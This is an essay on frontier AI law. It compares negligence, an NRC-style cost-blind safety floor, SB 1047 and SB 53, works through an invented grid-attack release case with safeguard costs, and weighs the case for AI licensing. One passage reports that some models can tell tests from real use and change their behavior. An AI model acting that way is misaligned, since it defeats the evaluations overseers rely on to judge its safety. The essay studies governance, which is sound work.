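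This kind of enforcement gives developers a legal incentive to make vague promises. If one developer promises 1,000 attempts to get dangerous instructions out of its model and makes only 900, it has broken its framework and may owe a fine. A competitor that promises "appropriate testing" and makes 50 attempts has probably complied. Publicity may push developers to be more specific, because customers, journalists and juries can recognize a vague framework. New York's demand for detail should also help a little, but an Illinois audit does not change the legal incentive.

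ARI raises the more serious problem that SB 53 does not require a company to reduce a substantial risk of catastrophe that it discovers in a model already in use. The company's framework might require this, if the company chose to include such a promise. Negligence law might too, but usually only after someone has been hurt. ARI contrasted SB 53 with the RAISE Act, which then required safeguards and banned unreasonably risky releases, but the amendment has since removed both provisions.

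The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which Newsom commissioned and whose advice shaped SB 53, warned that "transparency alone is insufficient" and used the tobacco industry as its example of companies distorting what the public knew. It recommended independent verification. California and New York left independent verification out of their laws, and Illinois adopted it only to check compliance.

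The argument that too little is known to write prescriptive rules has also weakened with time. In 2024 Anthropic thought such rules might begin to make sense in two or three years, and two years have now passed. By August 2026, according to ARI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a blueprint for federal legislation. A regulator could now start from companies' published frameworks, although it would have to avoid simply adopting the industry's average. Hand rejected that approach in his 1932 tugboat ruling, and ARI rejects it too.

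A minimum standard can also be useful without settling every hard question. An official may not know whether 300 or 3,000 failed attempts are enough to show that a model won't explain how to make a nerve agent, but can still reject a framework that requires no such testing. The three state laws give no official clear authority to reject even that framework, as long as the company describes its approach to each required subject and does what it says.

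## One release decision under each standard

Suppose a developer has trained a model that could help attackers damage a region's power grid. (The case and its numbers are invented.) A successful attack would cost $10 billion. The developer's best estimate from its tests is a 1 in 1,000 chance of such an attack each year the model is in use, but the developer can say with 95 percent confidence only that the chance is no higher than 1 in 100.

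It could add two safeguards. Safeguard A, a filter that blocks requests for help with attacks, costs $4 million a year and halves the chance. Safeguard B, which checks customers' identities and monitors their activity, costs $30 million a year and cuts whatever chance remains by 80 percent. The expected loss is the chance multiplied by $10 billion.

| Safeguards | Chance per year, best estimate | Expected loss | Chance per year, upper bound | Expected loss |
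|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | $10 million | 1 in 100 | $100 million |
| A | 1 in 2,000 | $5 million | 1 in 200 | $50 million |
| B | 1 in 5,000 | $2 million | 1 in 500 | $20 million |
| A and B | 1 in 10,000 | $1 million | 1 in 1,000 | $10 million |

### Reasonable care

Hand's formula compares the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it prevents. At the best estimate, A prevents $5 million in expected losses a year and costs $4 million, so a careful developer would install it. Adding B would prevent another $4 million but cost $30 million, so the developer could leave it out. At the upper bound, the prevented losses are ten times larger, so B prevents $40 million and the formula requires it.

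The formula uses the probability of harm, and an upper bound is a deliberately pessimistic estimate of that probability. Once A is in place, B is worth its cost only if the chance of harm without safeguards is above about 1 in 133. If 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 were the only possibilities, a court would have to think the higher one about 72 percent likely before the formula required B. A developer with these test results could therefore make a good case for leaving B out. A jury might still think badly of a company that knew the chance could be 1 in 100 and left B out to save $30 million.

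The final SB 1047 would have required the developer to keep its protocol and test records for as long as the model was available and for five years afterward. The developer would also have been wise to record why it rejected B. The yearly audit might have covered that decision, but a court would probably have examined it closely only after an attack.

If the developer had been careful but wrong, it would probably have owed the victims nothing, and they would have borne most of the $10 billion. A careless developer could have owed damages, which the California Legislature made harder to avoid. Its bill voided contracts that shifted liability to customers and let courts hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had purposely and unreasonably arranged their corporate structure to avoid paying.

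### A floor of 1 in 5,000

Now suppose that a regulator must find reasonable assurance of adequate protection before release, as the NRC does for a nuclear plant, and has decided that adequate protection means a yearly chance of no more than 1 in 5,000. (The NRC has no such number. This one stands in for the regulator's judgment.)

With A alone the chance is 1 in 2,000 and the model fails, but with both safeguards it is 1 in 10,000 and the model passes. The developer has to install B even though B costs $30 million and prevents only $4 million of expected loss, and if it can't afford B it can't release the model. Because B alone would bring the chance to exactly 1 in 5,000, the developer might ask to drop A, just as a nuclear plant's owner can choose among adequate methods, but doing so would leave no margin.

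These figures are the best estimates. At the upper bound, the two safeguards together leave a chance of 1 in 1,000, five times the limit. Whether the regulator has reasonable assurance therefore depends on how much uncertainty it will accept. At Oyster Creek, the NRC looked at the margin. Here the best estimate is half the limit, but the upper bound is ten times the best estimate, so a cautious regulator would probably decide that it lacks reasonable assurance.

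The developer could offer better evidence instead of adding another safeguard. A and B together cut the chance tenfold, so if further tests lowered the upper bound without safeguards from 1 in 100 to 1 in 500, the model would meet the floor even at the upper bound. If the tests came out badly, or nobody could agree on what they meant, the developer would have to wait, because it has the burden of proof.

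The regulator would need to see the analysis of how attackers could use the model, the test results, and evidence that the safeguards work as well as the developer thinks. If the regulator approved the model and later learned that the chance was higher than it had thought, it could order more protection whatever the cost. The order would help only while the developer still controlled the weights.

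Compensation is a separate matter. Kierans and colleagues explain that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for a nuclear accident at the most insurance the industry can get. An AI law could set a minimum for compensation without capping liability.

### Reasonable assurance without a floor

The June 2024 draft of SB 1047 required reasonable assurance against "unreasonable risk", and a court would probably have let the developer weigh cost in judging that risk. If the court counted the remaining risk as unreasonable whenever B was worth its cost, a developer releasing the model with A alone would have needed reasonable assurance that the chance without safeguards was below 1 in 133.

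The developer's best estimate is far below that, but its upper bound of 1 in 100 is slightly above. If reasonable assurance meant 95 percent confidence, the developer would have had to install B or keep testing. Tests that lowered the bound to 1 in 150 would have been enough. So even a standard that takes cost into account can require B, or at least more evidence, when the developer has to show that B isn't worth buying. Under reasonable care, the developer can act on its best estimate, provided it has investigated properly.

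The developer would have made this judgment itself, subject to an auditor's certificate starting in 2028. If its protocol was inadequate, the Attorney General could have sought penalties before any attack. The bill contained no guidance on choosing between, say, 80 and 95 percent confidence.

### A disclosure law

Under SB 53 the developer can choose a limit that A alone satisfies. If it commits in its framework to keeping the yearly chance below 1 in 1,500, it can release the model at 1 in 2,000. It needs evidence that it did what it promised, and the Attorney General, or an auditor in Illinois, can check that evidence against the framework.

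A badly wrong estimate does not by itself put the developer in breach of its framework, although victims could still sue for negligence. If the developer promised to run B and then switched it off, it could owe up to $1 million per violation, but it would save $30 million a year.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is an example of a detailed framework. It is voluntary, and Anthropic addresses SB 53's definitions in separate documents. For each dangerous capability, the policy recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely, or that their models won't cause one, but it sets no maximum probability. The chief executive and one other officer normally decide whether the company's own risk assessment is adequate, and the company must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. About once a year, a third party reviews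 only whether the company has followed the policy's procedures.

Earlier versions committed Anthropic to reducing the absolute risk from its models to acceptable levels, whatever its competitors did. The company dropped that commitment in 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the world could end up less safe. That may be true, but it means a competitor's conduct can affect how much risk a developer accepts. Under a floor, neither the competitor's conduct nor the price of B would affect the level of risk allowed.

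### Where would the probabilities come from?

The example so far has assumed that the developer has an estimate of 1 in 1,000, but real developers mostly measure what their models can do. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that nine of twelve companies' policies set thresholds for these capabilities. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, object that a capability is only the source of a risk. A developer can know that a model writes working attack code without knowing how many people will use the code to attack a power grid, or how often they will succeed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found "minimal detail" in OpenAI's framework on how the company determines the probability and severity of harm.

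To get from capability to risk, someone has to estimate each step in between. In the invented case, the developer might assume that 10 groups each try twice a year, and that each attempt has a 1 in 20,000 chance of success:

10 × 2 × 1/20,000 = 1 in 1,000

But if there are 30 groups, and each attempt has a 1 in 6,000 chance of success, the estimate is 1 in 100. Two errors of about a factor of three would move it from the best guess to the upper bound.

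In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried this method on nine kinds of cyberattack. They estimated the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage, first without AI and then with models that could solve benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, nine cybersecurity experts supplied the estimates for attackers using AI. For the other eight, the researchers had a language model play five different experts.

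The researchers also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario to compare them with the real experts. The two groups' estimates of the chance that each step of an attack would succeed differed by 6 percent on average. They differed much more on quantities such as the number of attackers, where the simulated experts' figures were up to 70 percent lower. The combined estimates of how much AI increased the total risk could differ between the two groups by more than a factor of ten.

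In the invented case, a disagreement that large could lead a court to require both safeguards under one group's estimate and neither under the other's. Under Hand's formula, A is worth buying only if the chance of harm without safeguards is above 1 in 1,250. Once A is in place, adding B is worth it only if that original chance is above 1 in 133. The two thresholds are less than a factor of ten apart. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They think the results are better suited to comparing risks and finding where experts disagree, which seems right.

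Their models estimate the average loss per year, but the invented case depends on the chance of one very large loss, and the researchers say people find such extremes hard to estimate intuitively. The models also assume that attackers can get around an AI model's safeguards, so the results couldn't show how much A or B would help. The researchers calibrated the "state of the art" to the AI models of October 2025, which newer models have since surpassed.

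Murray and colleagues, in their paper on method, compare AI with aviation. US aviation rules require failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Aviation engineers can partly check their estimates against long records of how parts fail, but AI has few such records, particularly for the worst outcomes. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes AI risk modeling as still at an early stage and warns that a single score can hide uncertainty by appearing more precise than it is.

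The safeguards need estimates too, because "halves the chance" assumes that the filter is on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that such a lapse lasted eleven months. In the invented case, if both A and B were off for two months, the chance over the whole year would be 1 in 4,000, and the model would miss the floor even though no one had changed it. As Ziosi and colleagues describe it, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to leave a safety margin in case tests fail to draw out a model's full abilities, the model becomes more capable after the assessment, or someone disables or gets around the safeguards.

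Tests can also mislead because, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, some models can distinguish a test from real use and change their behavior. Repeating the same test another thousand times would narrow the statistical uncertainty without correcting that error. *Dark Speculation* (2025) adds that nobody can list all the harmful events that frontier AI might cause, since some have never happened and nobody has thought of them.

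Expert surveys estimate the risks of AI, but a developer couldn't use those estimates for a single release. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10 percent for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk over the five years from 2025 to 2030. If the chance were the same every year, 10 percent would be about 1 in 50 per year. But that figure covers every AI system in the world, and the survey can't show how much of the risk any one model contributes.

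In practice, companies often describe risk in words rather than numbers. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". Without numbers, an outsider can't tell whether the estimate rose slightly or tenfold, and that difference could easily decide whether a model met a floor of 1 in 5,000.

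An outside reviewer can still judge the evidence behind a verbal estimate. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but found that the original report did not contain enough evidence to establish it. METR was persuaded partly by evidence that came after release, namely its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. A regulator that required reasonable assurance before release, and had only the report, might have had to refuse a model that METR now considers very low-risk in this respect.

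*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends telling whoever decides on a release how much confidence to place in a safety claim and where the main doubts lie. A developer could do that now. In the invented case, it would report both estimates, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and explain which assumptions account for the difference. This wouldn't settle how much doubt is acceptable, but it would show a regulator, auditor or jury what they were being asked to accept.

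### The standards compared

The first column assumes an AI regulator modeled on the NRC. The last row gives the result for Safeguard B in the invented case.

| Question | Adequate protection | SB 1047, June 2024 draft | SB 1047, final text | Disclosure law (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much risk is allowed? | What the regulator judges adequate, here 1 in 5,000 a year | No "unreasonable risk" of critical harm | No "unreasonable risk" of critical harm | Developer sets its own limit |
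| How much confidence? | Reasonable assurance, with no fixed percentage | Reasonable assurance, short of practical certainty | As much as reasonable care would produce | Developer chooses |
| Does cost count? | No | Probably yes | Yes | Developer may weigh it |
| Who decides? | Regulator | Developer, then an auditor from 2028, with a court if the state sues | Developer, with a court if the state sues | Developer |
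| When? | Before release | Developer decides before release; state can seek penalties before harm | Developer decides before release; large penalties need harm or an imminent threat | Developer decides before release; state can penalize a broken promise before harm |
| Must the developer install B? | Yes, and it may need better evidence too | Yes at 95 percent confidence, unless more tests lower the upper bound | Probably not at the best estimate; yes at the upper bound | Only if it promised to |

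## Should AI law set a safety floor regardless of cost?

In the invented release case, a regulator modeled on the NRC would have made the developer spend $30 million to prevent $4 million of expected loss. The argument for giving a real regulator that power has four premises:

1. Some harms from AI are so large that no private benefit justifies a substantial risk of them.
2. Lawmakers or a regulator can state what level of safety is adequate.
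3. A competent public body can judge whether a model reaches that level.
4. The available evidence is good enough to support the judgment.

In *Governing AI R&D*, a study of the legal obstacles, Mark and Scher (2025) write that developers should release frontier models only when the government can assure the public that the models are safe. ARI wants a federal regulator to set minimum standards but does not say what role cost should play. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) oppose strict licensing for now and want the government to build its expertise first.

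### Lives on both sides

The first premise is easy to accept when only a developer's profit is at stake, since few people would let a company run a real risk of mass death to protect its margins. It is harder to accept when taking the risk could save other people's lives.

Winter and Bullock note that some scholars argue for precaution on the grounds that even a tiny chance of an effectively infinite loss, such as human extinction, outweighs any finite benefit. They accept the logic but doubt that it settles much about AI, because the benefits of AI might be just as unbounded. A powerful model could help prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. They add that if democracies held back, authoritarian states would almost certainly continue the research.

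Suppose a model has a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of enabling an attack that kills a million people. The expected toll is 500 deaths a year. A safety floor that capped the risk at 1 in 10,000 would cut that to 100. But if meeting the floor slowed medical research enough that 1,000 more people died each year, the floor would cause more deaths than it prevented.

A defender of the floor can reply that the figure of 1,000 would come mostly from the developer, which has an incentive to inflate it. With a floor, the regulator doesn't have to choose between two guesses. Also, a delayed cure usually still arrives, but a society might not recover from the worst catastrophes. These are good reasons to distrust the calculation, but they don't prove that the floor would save lives overall.

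Nuclear law has two tiers, a floor set without regard to cost and a cost test above it, and this structure narrows the disagreement. A legislature could limit the floor to a few dangers, such as weapons of mass destruction, and let the regulator weigh costs for everything else. Most safety rules would then be subject to the cost test. But Judge Williams's worry that people might die for lack of a plant's electricity would remain, because it was an objection to the floor itself.

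Congress could instead write an AI law that forbids the regulator to consider money but lets it count the deaths that withholding a model would probably cause. That would answer Williams's objection, but developers would then have a reason to claim that their models were about to produce a cure. A developer making that claim would need to bear a heavy burden of proof.

Any floor also means accepting some risk of death. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic showed US lawmakers a draft bill limiting government action against advanced models to imminent, catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Critics objected that it would let companies dictate acceptable body counts. They can fairly object to companies making that choice, but a public regulator would have to make it too, because adequate protection doesn't mean zero risk.

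### Did the floor make nuclear power too expensive?

Nuclear regulation is the standard example of rules that caused deaths by blocking a useful technology. Winter and Bullock, explaining the appeal of leaving AI to the market, write that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that affordable nuclear power would have prevented. Longstreth and colleagues recount that in 1955 a member of the Atomic Energy Commission feared nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". Seventy years later, Executive Order 14300 accused the NRC of "throttling nuclear power development" and ignoring the risks of other energy sources.

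Licensing slowed down. The average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970. At the Beaver Valley plant, the first reactor took six years to go from construction permit to operating license (1970 to 1976), and the second took 13 (1974 to 1987). After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC stopped issuing operating licenses until February 1980. It also issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978.

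But utilities were already ordering fewer reactors before that accident. The revival of the 2000s is a better test, because the NRC expanded to prepare for it. By 2010 utilities had applied to build 28 reactors, but most of the expected construction never happened. A recession held down demand for electricity, and shale gas made competing power plants cheap. The industry had also lost many of its suppliers and skilled workers. Longstreth and colleagues also list new security rules and regulatory practices among the causes, so regulation was still part of the problem.

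However, nuclear regulation covers much more than the adequate-protection rule. In the 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission's caseload grew sixfold while its staff grew by half, so each person had about four times as much work. A court ruling in the early 1970s required environmental reviews and added about two years to pending decisions. ALARA and the rule on optional backfits already took cost into account, and some inspectors demanded more than any rule required. Letting the NRC consider cost when it set the floor would have fixed none of this. The adequate-protection requirement dates from 1954, so it was already law when a permit took 13 months.

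The floor can still be expensive. After Fukushima, plant owners had to pay for some of the equipment the NRC ordered, whatever it cost. Such expenses are hard to total over the decades because the NRC doesn't label which of its rules belong to the floor. An AI regulator could avoid this problem by labeling its rules from the start.

### Can a floor come before the rulebook?

Thousands of technical requirements give "adequate protection" a working meaning, and AI has few such requirements. An older industry shows what can happen when a legislature demands safety before anyone has defined it.

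In April 1838 the boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, leaving about 150 people dead or missing. Congress responded with a law requiring inspectors to check that boilers were safe and that boats carried "suitable" lifeboats, but it defined neither term. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review note, reports that local judges appointed the inspectors, some of whom had doubtful qualifications, and that each inspector applied his own idea of safety. When the *Henry Clay* was wrecked on the Hudson in 1852, it had two lifeboats for about 500 passengers, and at least 70 people died.

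Congress then specified boiler materials, a pressure test and the number of lifeboats. But enforcement remained local, and in 1865 the badly repaired and overloaded *Sultana* exploded, killing more than 1,700 people. In 1871 Congress created a central inspection service with power to make rules.

The note compares the 1838 law with SB 1047, which left a state agency to fill in the technical details later. The comparison is only partly right, because SB 1047 gave that job to a single agency, as Congress did in 1871. A vague standard seems to do the most damage when many scattered people interpret it. The Atomic Energy Commission also had an undefined standard and few rules in the 1950s, but it was the only body applying the standard, and it could refuse a license.

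A regulator can also start by requiring a result without prescribing the method. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organization RAND, sketches such a rule for AI security, under which developers must prevent sophisticated foreign governments from stealing or tampering with model weights. A rule like this could take effect before experts agree on the right locks and software. Its weakness is that a reviewer must make a partly subjective judgment about whether each developer's plan is good enough. Federal rules for chemical plants used 18 standards of this kind, and a 2020 audit found that the government had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for them in more than ten years.

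Misuse of a model is harder to define than theft of one. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), written by a group that included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed an initial set of standards. Developers would assess risks before release, let outside experts examine their models, follow set procedures for deciding whether and how to release them, and keep monitoring them afterward. These standards specify steps for developers to take but don't set a limit on acceptable risk, which a safety floor must do.

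Winter and Bullock warn that early rules go out of date and are hard to undo. Their example is a 1992 law on home taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. This is a strong objection to writing detailed tests into a statute, but a weaker one to a general standard that an agency interprets, since "adequate protection" has lasted through seventy years of changes in reactor technology.

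### Who would judge?

The NRC grew from about 3,100 staff and a budget of $669 million in 2005 to more than 4,000 staff and over $1 billion by 2010, when it was preparing for new reactors. After Three Mile Island, it began stationing two inspectors at every plant. It can refuse, suspend or revoke a license.

No American AI agency has comparable powers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, publishes guidance and tests models that companies submit voluntarily. NIST can set technical standards but can't punish anyone for ignoring them.

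The RAND study examined US security regimes in industries ranging from nuclear power to payment cards. These regimes are meant to protect data and facilities from theft and sabotage, so they bear only indirectly on whether a model is safe to release. Mitch and colleagues lacked the data to say which regime produces the best security, but they found that a regime needs a capable institution, clear requirements, ways to verify compliance and some means of enforcement, and that it works less well when any of these is weak.

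Several of their cases show how a floor could fail in practice:

- Health privacy law covers more than a million organizations. The office enforcing it lost 30 percent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, and at one point had only 60.
- The Defense Department let contractors certify their own cybersecurity. Audits in 2019 found that some lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in.
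- The electricity industry's own standards body couldn't compel companies to follow its rules until Congress gave it enforcement powers in 2005.
- A federal program that approves cloud computing services fell behind, and some agencies used unapproved services instead of waiting.

AI has one advantage here, because few companies train frontier models. A regulator could examine each of them closely with a much smaller staff than the NRC's, though it would compete with those companies for experts.

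Mitch and colleagues found that many regimes adjust their demands to a company's resources as well as its risks, so that small firms can cope. That practice fits badly with a safety floor that ignores cost, and the NRC is not allowed to follow it when requiring adequate protection, however poor the plant's owner. The AI regulator that Mitch and colleagues propose could impose fines starting at $10 million for the worst violations, but they suggest capping the total at around 2 percent of a company's revenue. A rich developer could pay the capped fine and ignore the rule. The plan would also let the regulator suspend training or release, and only that power would enforce a floor regardless of cost.

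A regulator also has to withstand pressure from the people who fund it. In 1998 a senator threatened to cut the NRC's budget by a third unless it adopted a more flexible approach to oversight. The resulting system won praise from industry and from a former head of the Union of Concerned Scientists' nuclear safety project, so the pressure may have done some good. But legislators could use the same threat to weaken a safety floor.

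Winter and Bullock conclude that governments should spend heavily on expertise now, because hiring specialists and setting up secure testing takes years. Someone who wants a safety floor can agree. The disagreement is over whether an agency that is still learning should have the power to refuse a model, as the Atomic Energy Commission had with reactors.

### Legal obstacles to licensing a model

Mark and Scher think a US law requiring government approval before release could survive in court if Congress drafted it carefully. An existing agency probably couldn't impose such a requirement alone. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide questions of major economic or political importance, and no agency has such authorization for AI capabilities. The president could try to use the Defense Production Act, but Congress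 wrote it to secure supplies for national defense, not to keep products off the market.

In 2024 the Supreme Court also told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. An AI law that, like the Atomic Energy Act, didn't mention cost would therefore leave judges to decide whether regulators may consider it. If Congress wants a safety floor that applies regardless of cost, it should write that into the law.

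Federal rulemaking is also slow. A major rule can spend 90 days in White House review, 30 to 60 days open for public comment, and another 90 days in final review. That is seven or eight months, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer the comments. An agency that rushes risks having a court strike down the rule as "arbitrary" or "capricious" because the agency didn't support it with evidence. Congress could shorten the process, and emergency or military rules can already skip parts of it.

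The First Amendment poses a problem for AI law that never arose in nuclear licensing. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms as speech, because people write and discuss them, but probably not weights, which only instruct a machine. They also expect courts to treat a model's output as the speech of the person using it. The Supreme Court hasn't decided any of these questions.

If a court treated licensing as a restraint on speech, it could require clear standards, prompt decisions and access to judicial review, and make the government justify each refusal. Nuclear law, by contrast, makes the applicant prove its case, and "adequate" is not a clear standard. A court might waive these safeguards for a scheme that did not depend on the content of a model's output. But a test of whether a model will provide instructions for making a bioweapon does depend on that content, so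 one of the most important tests would be among the easiest to challenge.

Courts could still uphold such a test. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack. Mark and Scher think this precedent fits biological weapons better than the more abstract danger of losing control of an AI system.

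Congress may stop states from setting a safety floor. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that a bipartisan House draft would bar states for three years from passing or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators also want to override state AI laws, while creating a duty of care for developers and a federal power to block unsafe models. That would combine negligence law's usual standard with a power more like the NRC's. Whether cost mattered would depend largely on how the bill defined "unsafe".

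A narrower bill from Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). It would not require anyone to find a model safe before release.

### A reactor stays where it was built

The NRC can study the earthquakes, floods and population at a particular site, and the reactor it approves will stay there. Anderljung and colleagues give three reasons why frontier models are harder to regulate. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed. Developers have trouble preventing misuse after release. Models can also spread quickly, beyond the reach of their original safeguards.

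Evidence that a model is safe has to cover deliberate misuse as well as accidents. Unlike an earthquake at a nuclear plant, an attacker will look for a model's weakest safeguard and tell others how to get past it. Nuclear operators also have to guard against saboteurs, but a saboteur has to reach the plant, while a model's user can be anywhere.

The same floor would require much stronger evidence before publishing a model's weights than before a controlled release, because nobody can recall published weights. A developer could also start with a small group of vetted users, much as the Atomic Energy Commission required new reactors to reach full power in stages.

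A safety floor also can't give the public adequate protection from a harm if it covers only some of the models capable of causing it. *Boiler Wrecks* cites a projection that the cost of training a model with 10^26 operations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. The NRC knows where all 94 operating reactors are, but an AI regulator might face a growing number of developers. The cheaper models would have fallen below SB 1047's main cost threshold, so the law would not have covered them at all.

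If the evidence is too weak to show whether a model is safe enough, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the developer must prove that the model is safe enough, a safety floor bans it until the science improves, which is what Winter and Bullock dislike about the strictest forms of precaution. The floor would block few models if the government instead had to prove that they were not safe enough, as the First Amendment might require.

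The evidence is weaker for some dangers than for others. Government hackers could try to steal a developer's weights, as Mitch and colleagues propose, and inspectors could check that a shutdown system works. Estimating how often people will misuse a model is much harder. A legislature could start with a safety floor for security and shutdown that applies regardless of cost, and let regulators weigh costs for misuse until the estimates improve. Some of the worst harms would fall outside the floor for a time, but regulators could tell whether a developer had met it.
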